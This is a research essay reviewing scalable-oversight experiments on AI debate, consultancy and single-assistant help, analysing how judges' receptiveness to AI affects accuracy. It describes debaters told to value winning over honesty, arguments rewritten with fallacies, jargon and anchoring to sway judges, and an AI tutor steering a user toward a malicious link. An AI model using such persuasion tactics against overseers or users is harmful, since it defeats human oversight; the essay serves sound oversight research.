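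In a reply to Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), one of the researchers who ran the original consultancy experiments gave a similar reason for using a coin toss. If a model is 90% accurate, an overseer who always defers to it will be right 90% of the time without supervising it, which makes it hard to tell whether a supervision method adds anything. With even odds, any accuracy above 50% has to come from the protocol or from what the judge already knows.

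Recchia and colleagues prefer open consultancy because real overseers may know, or be able to guess, what the AI thinks. They want to find out whether this knowledge makes people agree with wrong answers, and whether a protocol does better than simply deferring to the AI. They can't answer the second question with ordinary consultancy, because it makes deference useless by design.

Which version is more informative depends on how the verdicts are used. If a developer uses them to train the AI, the AI's incentive to be right depends on how much more often a right answer earns approval than a wrong one. This difference, H − F, is 38 percentage points for the neutral judge and 24 for the other two. Accuracy in ordinary consultancy measures the same thing, because accuracy equals ½ + (H − F)/2 when p is 50%. In open consultancy, the accepting judge scores far higher than the neutral one (87%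 against 69%), even though it gives the AI less incentive to be right.

Roger notes that, in the extreme case, a judge who trusts the AI completely gives it the maximum reward every time, so training can no longer change the AI. He therefore recommends that judges score the justification as if the AI had not chosen its side.

If a person will instead act on each verdict directly, the judge's accuracy at the AI's real error rate matters more, and the accepting judge is the better choice. But the AI may be wrong unusually often on the questions that reach a human. The reply to Roger suggests concentrating supervision on cases where the AI errs, which would bring the odds that the AI is right back towards even.

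### A comparison that depended on the judges

*Beyond AI advice* compares two procedures for combining human and AI judgment. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides, so the person's receptiveness can affect the result. In the alternative, a person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Receptiveness can't affect the alternative because neither person sees the AI's answer before giving their own. The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

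People in the usual procedure who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so on average people were poor at telling good advice from bad and leaned towards rejecting both.

When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. According to the paper's formulas, which assume that people and the AI make mistakes independently, the alternative procedure should give 69% accuracy. Someone who saw the AI's answer and followed it at the average rates above would reach 64%. With the same discrimination and a neutral criterion, they would reach 73%. The better procedure for this task therefore depends on how readily people accept the AI's answer.

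The researchers' model correctly predicted which procedure would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is good evidence that the criterion can affect a ranking in practice, although most of the AIs gave short recommendations rather than arguments. The result is weaker evidence about receptiveness to AI, because people who keep their first answer may be just as reluctant to take advice from a person.

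Protocols can also limit the role of receptiveness without hiding the AI's output. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol in which the judge accepts a claim only if it passes specified checks. A judge who likes the AI can still carry out a check carelessly, but can't accept the claim just because the AI made it.

### Is debate immune?

The worked example assumed that debate is equally accurate with every judge. This seems reasonable because both debaters are AIs, so a judge who tends to believe AIs has no reason to favour either. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports some evidence that fits this idea. Its model judges became more accurate when a consultant argued for the truth and much less accurate when it did not, while their accuracy was steadier in debate. But a judge's attitude to AI could still affect the outcome of a debate in several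 ways.

A sceptical judge may discount both debaters and rely on their own opinion. In the lighthouse example, suppose the debate, taken at face value, favours answer A over answer B by 3 to 1. A judge who starts undecided and takes it at face value ends at 75% for A. A sceptic who also starts undecided but gives the AIs' arguments half the usual weight (in log odds) ends at 63%, less confident but still correct. But if both judges start out thinking B is twice as likely as A, the first ends at 60% for A and the sceptic at 46%, so the sceptic picks B. Discounting is therefore more likely to change verdicts on real topics, where judges already have opinions, than on a hidden story.

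Average accuracy may not reveal these effects. Carro and colleagues instructed a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Its average accuracy barely changed after a debate (from 52% to 51%) and fell slightly after a consultancy (from 52% to 48%). But debate raised accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raised it from 11% to 21% when the belief was false.

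We would expect the consultancy result if the judge sometimes followed a consultant that was right half the time, since this pulls both groups' accuracy towards 50%. The experiment varied prior belief rather than receptiveness, and the judge was a model. Still, it shows that a moderator can have large, opposite effects that nearly cancel out in the average. The effects of receptiveness could be hidden in the same way, especially if a study doesn't measure it.

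Judges may also put in less effort. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI as a signal detection task and warns that lapses in attention or motivation can make people miss important cues. A judge who thinks AI arguments are worthless may skim the debate, and a judge who is impressed by both debaters may go with the more fluent one. Suppose skimming lowers the sceptical judge's accuracy in debate from 66% to 60% but leaves their accuracy in ordinary consultancy at 62%. That judge would then be more accurate with consultancy than with debate. It is conjecture that judges behave this way, and a sceptic who skims debates may skim consultancies too.

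Finally, the judge may know which answer the AI favours. Recchia and colleagues call the resulting bias an "implicit consultancy effect", and say that ideally a debate judge would not know which side the AI is on. This may be hard to arrange. When developers use debate to grade an answer the AI has already given, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes, the judge can easily infer which answer the AI prefers. A judge who trusts the AI can then side with the debater defending that answer.

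Suppose the favoured answer is right 90% of the time and the judges shift their criterion for accepting it by one unit in either direction, as in the worked example. Accuracy in debate is then about 86% for accepting judges, 66% for neutral ones and 34% for sceptical ones. Debate is now about as sensitive to receptiveness as open consultancy, where the figures were 87%, 69% and 37%. But the ranking is now the same with all three judges, because receptiveness affects both protocols almost equally. A comparison is most likely to mislead when judges can tell what the AI thinks in one protocol but not in the other.

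Kenton and colleagues' comparison of open consultancy with open debate did not test this possibility. In open debate, one debater defends the answer the AI would choose itself. The researchers reused ordinary debates and identified that debater afterwards, so the judges were not told which side the AI preferred.

### Who the overseers will be

The fourth premise is that the judges in experiments differ in receptiveness from future overseers. Carro and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants, and required English as a first language and a 95% approval rate for past work. Recchia and colleagues used Prolific for one study. For the other, they hired freelancers in the United Kingdom who had completed a trial version of the task promptly and cooperatively.

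The people who check a frontier model's work may instead be specialists its developer employs or hires. They may use AI all day and know its typical mistakes. They might assume the model is competent, as Recchia and colleagues suggest, or rely on it less than lay people would, as national security professionals did in Logg and colleagues' study. Overseers may well differ from crowd workers in their receptiveness to AI, but it is unclear in which direction.

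The difference may also change over time. If AIs make fewer mistakes, people will have good reason to become more receptive, and judges recruited today may be too sceptical to represent the overseers of a later model. The worked example suggests that greater receptiveness would change accuracy in ordinary consultancy by only a few points, but could raise it a lot in open consultancy, even if judges got no better at spotting the AI's errors.

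## Debate experiments with human judges: what was measured and what was not

If receptiveness affects how well debate works, debate experiments with human judges may contain some evidence of this effect. Most of the researchers were studying other things, such as judges' prior beliefs about the topic. But some recorded each judge's answer before and after the judge heard from the AI, which shows who followed the AI and when.

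In the first trials, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text, according to Carro and colleagues. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debates were longer and concerned stories the judge could not read. Their debaters were mainly people, so we can learn little from their results about how judges react to AI. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate similar questions. According to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, non-expert human judges in that work reached up to 88% accuracy.

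Two later experiments replaced the hidden stories with topics on which people already had beliefs.

### Two experiments on prior belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues compared debate with ordinary consultancy on 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. They surveyed 650 Americans on Prolific and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

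Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o as consultant or as both debaters, and then answered again. Judges could ask questions in either protocol. The AIs could cite web pages, including pages of misinformation that supported the false answer, but judges had to rely on what the AIs wrote about those pages. The researchers told the AIs in the prompt that winning mattered more than complete honesty. Judges read guidelines on how to take part and interpret the arguments. The paper's description of these guidelines does not mention a warning that a consultant would be wrong half the time.

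Before each session, judges rated their experience with tools such as ChatGPT from 0 to 100. They were not asked how much they trusted AI.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in five experiments, and each person judged a single item. The topics were technologies such as 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about the technology, for example that people have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. The researchers called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and aimed for roughly equal numbers of each.

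Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. In one case, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The debater for the false statement had to argue as if no reliable supersonic aircraft existed. It said that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist, and its opponent responded by citing Concorde.

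The debate's introductory screen called the two sides "Debater 1" and "Debater 2" and did not mention AI. If some judges assumed that people had written the arguments, their attitude to AI could not have affected their verdicts. Carro and colleagues do not describe asking judges about their attitudes to AI or their use of it.

### Debate protected answers that were already right

Debate did better than consultancy in both experiments. On the COVID-19 claims, it raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. On the technology questions, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

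The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how many judges changed their minds in each direction:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19: wrong first answers that judges corrected | 45% (74 of 165) | 46% (79 of 173) |
| COVID-19: right first answers that judges abandoned | 15% (43 of 283) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Technology: wrong first answers that judges corrected | 35% (19 of 54) | 41% (16 of 39) |
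| Technology: right first answers that judges abandoned | 11% (4 of 38) | 44% (18 of 41) |

Judges corrected their mistakes about as often in consultancy as in debate. Debate did better because far fewer judges gave up a right answer. On the COVID-19 claims, judges in consultancy gave up 85 right answers, and the consultant had argued against 71 of them. In debate, a judge who hears the same misleading case also hears a reply to it.

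Judges' average confidence on the technology questions rose from 57 to 73 in consultancy, where accuracy did not improve, and from 58 to 68 in debate, where it did. The COVID-19 study used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy.

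Receptive judges should abandon more right answers when a consultant argues for the wrong one, but also correct more of their mistakes when it argues for the right one. These effects cancel out only if the judge starts at 50% accuracy. Judges of the COVID-19 claims started at about 61%. They would have stayed there if they had ignored the consultant, and fallen to 49% if they had always followed it. So when judges already know something about the topic, high receptiveness reduces accuracy in ordinary consultancy.

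### Were the judges comparable?

Neither experiment compared randomly assigned groups, as far as the published reports show, so differences between the judges may have distorted the comparison.

In the COVID-19 experiment, all 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had already completed several consultancies. Initial accuracy was within two points in the two protocols, so they did not start the debates with much more knowledge. But they may have read more carefully or learned to notice what an AI leaves out, and either would make debate look better. The ten-point difference in final accuracy therefore probably overstates debate's advantage, though it is hard to say by how much.

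Carro and colleagues recruited different people for each protocol and do not report assigning them at random. The debate judges began ten points behind the consultancy judges, mainly because of judges with erroneous general beliefs, who started at 20% in debate and 37.5% in consultancy. These judges also made up 49% of the debate group and 40% of the consultancy group.

The debate judges' low starting accuracy is probably not the only reason they improved. They started at 41% on a question with two options, so their accuracy would be expected to rise to about 50% if they all simply guessed again. But guessing again would also have made about half of the judges with right answers switch to wrong ones, and only 4 out of 38 did.

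Debate's low start inflated its 16-point gain somewhat, because there were more mistakes to correct, but it also reduced debate's lead in final accuracy. If both groups had started at 50% and switched at the rates in the table, debate would have ended at about 62% and consultancy at about 49%. Debate's gain would have shrunk to 12 points, but its lead over consultancy would have grown from 9 points to 14.

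Carro and colleagues do not report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. A simple test on the final accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.24, so the nine-point difference could be due to chance. The difference in how many judges abandoned correct answers is much clearer (p < 0.01), although it is only one of several possible comparisons.

The protocols also differed in that people in consultancy could question the consultant, whereas people in debate read a finished transcript. Pay averaged £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, which may have affected how hard people tried. These differences don't suggest that the debate judges were more or less receptive to AI than the other judges, but without random assignment or a measure of receptiveness we can't rule it out.

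### Why sceptics gained less from debate

In the COVID-19 experiment, final accuracy was higher in debate than in consultancy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs (p < 0.01) and by 4.7 points among sceptical judges (p = 0.2). A caption in the paper also gives p < 0.01 for the difference among sceptical judges, but that doesn't fit the number of sessions.

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points both for judges with mainstream beliefs (from 64.2% to 71.1%) and for sceptical judges (from 62.0% to 69.0%). With consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among mainstream judges but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptical ones. Averaging these two changes gives a loss of only about one point.

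Even this difference between the groups is uncertain. The researchers tested whether the effect of belief depended on the protocol, using a regression that accounted for repeated verdicts from the same person. The odds ratio for this interaction was 1.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13). The interval includes 1, which would mean no interaction, so the data are compatible with debate having the same advantage in both groups. Debate's advantage was significant in only one group, but that doesn't establish that the groups differ.

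Still, the consultancy sessions contain the closest thing to a measure of receptiveness in these debate experiments. The paper breaks them down by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer. This makes it possible to calculate how often each group followed it:

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the consultant disagreed and was right | 78% (31 of 40) | 72% (31 of 43) |
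| Switched when the consultant disagreed and was wrong | 61% (46 of 76) | 39% (25 of 64) |
| Moved away from a consultant that agreed with them | 9% (10 of 111) | 18% (21 of 114) |

Judges who were sceptical about COVID-19 also seem to have been more sceptical of the consultant than mainstream judges were. They followed it less often when it was wrong, and were twice as likely to abandon their answer when it agreed with them. Sceptical judges still switched their answer in about half of their disagreements with the consultant, and mainstream judges in two thirds, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement from the consultant often triggered resistance.

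Across all the consultancy sessions, both groups leaned toward accepting the consultant's answer, with a signal detection criterion (c) of about −0.8 for mainstream judges and −0.5 for sceptical ones. Sceptical judges were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for mainstream judges. Sceptical judges were also eight points more accurate after consultancy. The difference in criterion explains only around two of those points, and most of the rest comes from their better discrimination. That may also reflect receptiveness, if mainstream judges examined the arguments less closely because they trusted the consultant, but it could equally reflect which claims each group happened to get.

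These calculations deserve caution because each group had only 34 people, who contributed several sessions each, and nobody planned the comparison in advance. More importantly, the experiment can't show whether sceptical judges followed the consultant less because they were less receptive to AI in particular, or because they distrusted the health authorities it cited or anyone who tries to persuade them.

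The slider for AI experience could have helped here. The researchers controlled for experience in their regressions, but they report the coefficients for belief and not the one for experience. They also tested whether debate's advantage varied with belief, but not whether it varied with experience. Experience is also a weak substitute for trust in the specific AI being used, as the research on frequent chatbot users suggests.

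Rahman and colleagues also tried to reproduce the human verdicts with GPT-4o, with and without telling it each judge's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. These details helped only in consultancy, where they raised agreement with the human verdicts from 52.2% to 64.7%. In debate, agreement was 67.9% without them and 66.1% with them. This fits the idea that a judge's characteristics matter more when there is only one advisor, although the test measured how well a model imitates people. The details did not include attitudes to AI.

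### Model judges and juries

Carro and colleagues also ran their experiments with language models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4. Its average accuracy barely changed after debate because accuracy rose in one of its two belief groups and fell in the other.

This pattern was stronger when the judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different one about the same technology. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% among judges with true beliefs and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% among judges with false ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 51.0%.

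GPT-5.2 showed the same split as Claude, but debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy both when its beliefs were true (from 97.0% to 100%) and when they were false (from 3.5% to 20.2%). People did not polarise either. Debate raised accuracy from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with true general beliefs and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with false ones. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but both are increases.

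Models are a poor guide to how human judges would respond to debate, and probably to how receptiveness would affect them. Some of the models' verdicts depended on irrelevant features, such as the order of the arguments. Without an assigned belief, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. The instructions may also have confused the models, which were told both to respond from the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

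Juries might reduce the influence of any one judge's attitude. Carro and colleagues put people who had separately read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any human protocol in the study.

Letting people discuss the debate did not further improve their accuracy. Among groups of human judges, accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Participants' accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to people or models, so this version did not test how people respond to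 a fellow juror they know to be an AI.

Voting can cancel out differences between judges, but it can't correct a tendency they all share. If one juror believes the AI too readily and another too reluctantly, their errors may offset each other. If all three are heavy chatbot users who assume the AI is competent, the majority will be as receptive as each of them. For example, in the model juries, when two of three copies of Claude held the false belief, the majority was right only 12.1% of the time, both before and after the debate.

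Juries of seven different model judges became more accurate after discussing the case, rising from 58.3% to 64.3%, while juries of seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Members of the varied juries differed both in their underlying models and in the demographic profiles the researchers gave them, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Nobody has tested juries whose members differ in receptiveness.

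### When the wording moves the verdict

The way an argument is written can also sway judges. Liu and colleagues created debates about four detective stories. One side argued for the real culprit and the other for an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment, by returning repeatedly to early information (anchoring), using logical fallacies, adding professional-sounding jargon, or making the text longer. They left the other side's text unchanged. The 369 judges earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

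The rewriting moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone because few judges saw each style.

This influence comes from the message rather than the source. Both sides had the same kind of author, so a judge who tends to believe AI had no reason to favour the side with more jargon. The researchers also applied each style to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, so the result doesn't depend on which side was right. AI can therefore lead a judge to a wrong verdict even if the judge isn't receptive to AI. An experimenter who measured only how often judges followed a consultant couldn't separate the effect of skilful writing from that of receptiveness.

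The 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of an average attempt at manipulation, because Liu and colleagues screened the rewritten debates. They tested each one on six language models and regenerated it unless at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. This screening makes sense for finding out whether people are vulnerable. A debater trained against human judges might gain more than 8.6 points.

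Judges may resist the manipulation if they notice it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But judges were asked which side was manipulated after they gave their verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who focused on other things, such as motive, though this is also only a correlation.

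The paper also reports a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories themselves, for instance if the innocent suspects looked guiltier in the second pair of stories.

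The background questionnaire had six questions, which covered age, education, professional roles, experience of debating and of judging debates, and familiarity with detective puzzles. None was about AI, so we can't tell whether receptive judges were easier to manipulate. For example, someone who thinks of AI as an expert might be more impressed by its technical language, and someone who distrusts AI might be quicker to notice a fallacy. The omission doesn't undermine the main result, because a fixed schedule spread people across the different versions regardless of their attitudes.

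The study's participants came from 35 countries, with the largest groups in the United Kingdom, South Africa and Egypt. Attitudes to AI differ between countries, so these judges may have varied more in receptiveness than the Americans in the COVID-19 experiment, but the questionnaire can't be used to check this.

### From prior belief to receptiveness

The strongest argument for treating the results on prior belief as evidence about receptiveness is that they show a judge's characteristics can matter. Claude's verdicts show this clearly, and the COVID-19 consultancies suggest it may also be true of people. If judges' beliefs about a topic can matter, their beliefs about AI might too.

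A judge's prior belief gives one debater an advantage from the start, whereas receptiveness should favour neither unless the judge can tell which answer the AI prefers. A finding that prior belief moderates the effect of debate would therefore not show that receptiveness does too.

Consultancy is more useful for distinguishing a strong prior belief from low receptiveness. Either can stop a judge from following the consultant, but a prior belief does so only when the consultant argues against it, whereas an unreceptive judge resists whichever side the consultant argues. The COVID-19 data weakly suggest low receptiveness, because sceptical judges were less likely to follow the consultant when it disagreed with them and more likely to move away from its position when it agreed. Prior belief about the claim alone would not easily explain why they moved away from a consultant that agreed with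 them.

The COVID-19 experiment is hard to interpret as a study of prior belief because the researchers sorted people by their views on the pandemic, which probably correlate with trust in experts, institutions and technology. If sceptical judges were also less receptive to AI, receptiveness could explain some of the difference between the groups that looks like an effect of belief. The technology experiment has less of this problem, since there is little reason to think that people who are wrong about supersonic aircraft have unusual feelings about AI.

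Experiments with human judges provide only weak evidence that any of these characteristics changes the advantage of debate. The only formal test gave p = 0.13. In the technology experiment, people with false general beliefs gained 24 points from debate and people with true ones gained 9, but those with false beliefs also had far more mistakes to correct. Debate did better than consultancy in both groups in both experiments, so these results don't suggest that a different mix of beliefs would have reversed the ranking.

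Receptiveness therefore probably affects how often judges follow a lone consultant, but it seems unlikely to make consultancy better than debate. The best available data for answering this directly about these judges come from the COVID-19 experiment, and Rahman and colleagues have made them public. Researchers could use the slider ratings to test whether debate's lead was larger among judges with more experience of AI, though with 68 judges, only a large difference would be likely to show up.

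## Experiments with a single AI assistant: deference and its limits

In experiments with a single AI assistant, as in open consultancy, the AI chooses its own answers, so deferring to it can be a good policy. This makes deference hard to interpret. Judges may defer because they were already inclined to believe AI before the experiment, because they know how accurate this particular AI is, or because checking is tedious.

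### Answering what you know

In the 2022 experiments by Bowman and colleagues, people chatted freely with an assistant from Anthropic while answering four-option exam questions or questions about a story they had little time to read. On the exam questions, people and the model each scored 57% alone. The best prompting method raised the model's score to 66%, and people using the model scored 75%. On the stories, people scored 49% alone, the model scored 59% (67% with the best prompting method), and people using the model scored 77%.

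Participants asked the model for facts before asking for an answer, restarted the conversation to see whether it would answer the same way, and asked for quotations they could look up in the story. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. Unlike real overseers, they saw the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which methods worked.

Recchia and colleagues later analysed the transcripts and suggested that much of the success on the exam questions may have had a simpler cause, with people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This would explain why people took 4.5 turns on average in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, and why they did best when they didn't consult the model at all.

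A rough calculation supports this explanation. If people knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score 57% alone, as they did. If they instead took the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

This matches the score they actually got with the model, so cross-examining it may have added nothing. However, the model was probably less accurate than usual on the questions people didn't know. If so, deference alone would have produced a score below 75%. Hard questions may also have caused both the long conversations and the mistakes.

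On the stories, where people could check the model's quotations against the text, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy. Such checking is closer to what oversight researchers hope for. Deferring only when you don't know the answer is sensible, but it no longer improves on the model's own answers once the model knows everything the judge knows.

### When following the AI beats judging it

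In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues made it hard for judges to rely on their own knowledge. They asked 192 people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions alone, then answered them again after chatting with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. It had correctly answered three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

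Judged only by accuracy, participants deferred too little to the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was originally wrong, though in 20 of those 72 the model had itself switched to the right answer during the chat. They failed to reach it in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model was originally right. When they departed from the model's original answer, they were therefore right only about 41% of the time.

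Their scepticism sometimes helped. In 40 of the 72 successes, they got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining its responses to different questions. A method that depends on contradictions may fail with a model that makes consistent mistakes or deceives competently.

Before the chat, half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments reduced their shift toward the model's answer from 1.60 to 1.07 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Someone who started at 50% would move to 83% without the arguments and 74% with them.

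In an exploratory analysis, judges who read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test found no significant benefit. The probabilities they gave were further from the truth on average, because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) raises the same question about copying the AI in a more practical setting. A court grants a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond, so court staff need to check that the creditor's papers are in order. In the study, 66 law students each checked 12 debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Randomly chosen students had an AI assistant that indicated whether each requirement was satisfied and cited passages in the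 case file.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and took 26% less time per requirement. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for unaided students, 94% for aided students and 93% for the assistant alone, so a student could have got most of the gain in accuracy by accepting every recommendation. Aided students beat the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant.

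The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students avoided. Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well they found defects, because most papers were in order. With the assistant, they found 94% of the 18 cases where the creditor had requested too much, and 61% without it. With or without help, they found only half of the six cases where the record of who had owned the debt was faulty. An overseer looking for rare failures should therefore measure the share of those failures that judges catch, as well as overall accuracy.

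### Adopting right and wrong suggestions

People seem to have trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones when a question is too hard for them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the questions where the model was least confident, 46 participants saw its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

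The second figure overstates how often the model misled people. When the model was wrong, 22% of the answers people adopted from it were still correct, presumably because its second suggestion was sometimes right. So people gave one of its incorrect suggestions in about 48% of the cases where the model was wrong.

AI assistance raised accuracy by 17 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points on questions it got wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance, but it doesn't show that people made a mistake, because anyone who listens to an advisor benefits most when the advisor is right. Accuracy on the questions the model got wrong also did not fall below the unaided level of 19%, as it would have if the suggestions had done harm.

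Rejecting the suggestions wasn't clearly better either. When the model was wrong, people who rejected its suggestions were right 29% of the time, compared with 22% for those who adopted one. In a sample this small, that gap could easily be chance. The "unaided" group could also search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some of its members may have been taking advice from a chatbot.

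The same study shows that an AI can influence the verdict without giving judges an answer to accept or reject. In a second kind of help, GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones, people helped with those it was unsure of, and it combined the results into a final answer. Some of the original questions were about whether an AI in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the question about this transcript into ten smaller ones on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, none of which asked whether the tutor was suspicious.

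This method got every deception question in that part of the test wrong, though there were few of them. A sceptical participant could have answered each gardening question carefully without influencing the verdict that mattered.

### Showing evidence or conclusions

Jain and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what an assistant should show. Their AI rated 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while unaided people averaged 75.1%. To combine the two, the researchers sampled up to 50 AI ratings per sentence and used the share that agreed as the AI's confidence. They accepted the AI's rating when confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3%.

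The combination was 89.3% accurate. When the people also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, it reached 91.3%.

This approach depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from a similar combination, and on their deception questions the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The method may therefore fail on the questions that matter most for safety.

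To find out which kinds of help people used well, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 raters. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The results for three groups on the 280 sentences show how evidence and conclusions affected people differently:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
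|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and ratings | 86% | 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The 45% and the last two columns are calculated from the published averages, counting a rater as accepting the AI's answer whenever the rater's rating matched the AI's. The quotations mainly helped people tell when the AI was right. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and ratings, they agreed with it more often but were not much better than unaided raters at telling when it was right.

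The drop in accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong is statistically significant (p < 0.001). People also did worse on these sentences when they saw only a rating and a confidence score, but the drop was not significant when they saw the rating alone. The overall difference between quotations alone (73%) and quotations with reasoning and ratings (70%) could be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues call the drop over-reliance because people did worse on these sentences than they would have done without help. But the raters in the last row were not clearly too willing to agree with the AI. Given their discrimination and an AI that is right 60.5% of the time, the best criterion is about −0.45, and raising theirs from −0.60 to that value would barely have changed their accuracy. They had the same quotations as the group above them but seem to have used them less. We would expect this if some raters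 stopped examining the evidence once they saw a conclusion, though the longer text may also have distracted them.

### Does deference save effort?

If people defer to avoid work, paying them for accuracy should reduce deference. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. With the bonus, unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67% against 61%), so it probably made people try harder. But it didn't reduce over-reliance among people who saw the AI's reasoning and ratings.

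Every form of assistance also increased the average time people spent per sentence, so they were not just copying the rating. However, they may have spent the extra time reading the AI's output instead of checking it.

The law students saved time, especially on requirements that involved searching many pages. Their accuracy also rose on most of these requirements, so they probably saved effort on finding evidence rather than on judging it. But when Xu and colleagues read through individual questions, they found that on tedious ones, such as deeply nested logical expressions, people seemed to rely on wrong suggestions instead of doing careful work they could have done alone. This supports the effort explanation, though it is the researchers' interpretation of a few questions rather than a test.

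The results of Recchia and colleagues' second experiment are harder to explain by laziness. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on much the same topics as before. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They gave a probability before seeing the answer, after seeing it and after the research.

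On average, the research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in the second wave, who received a $15 bonus for nearly every right answer.

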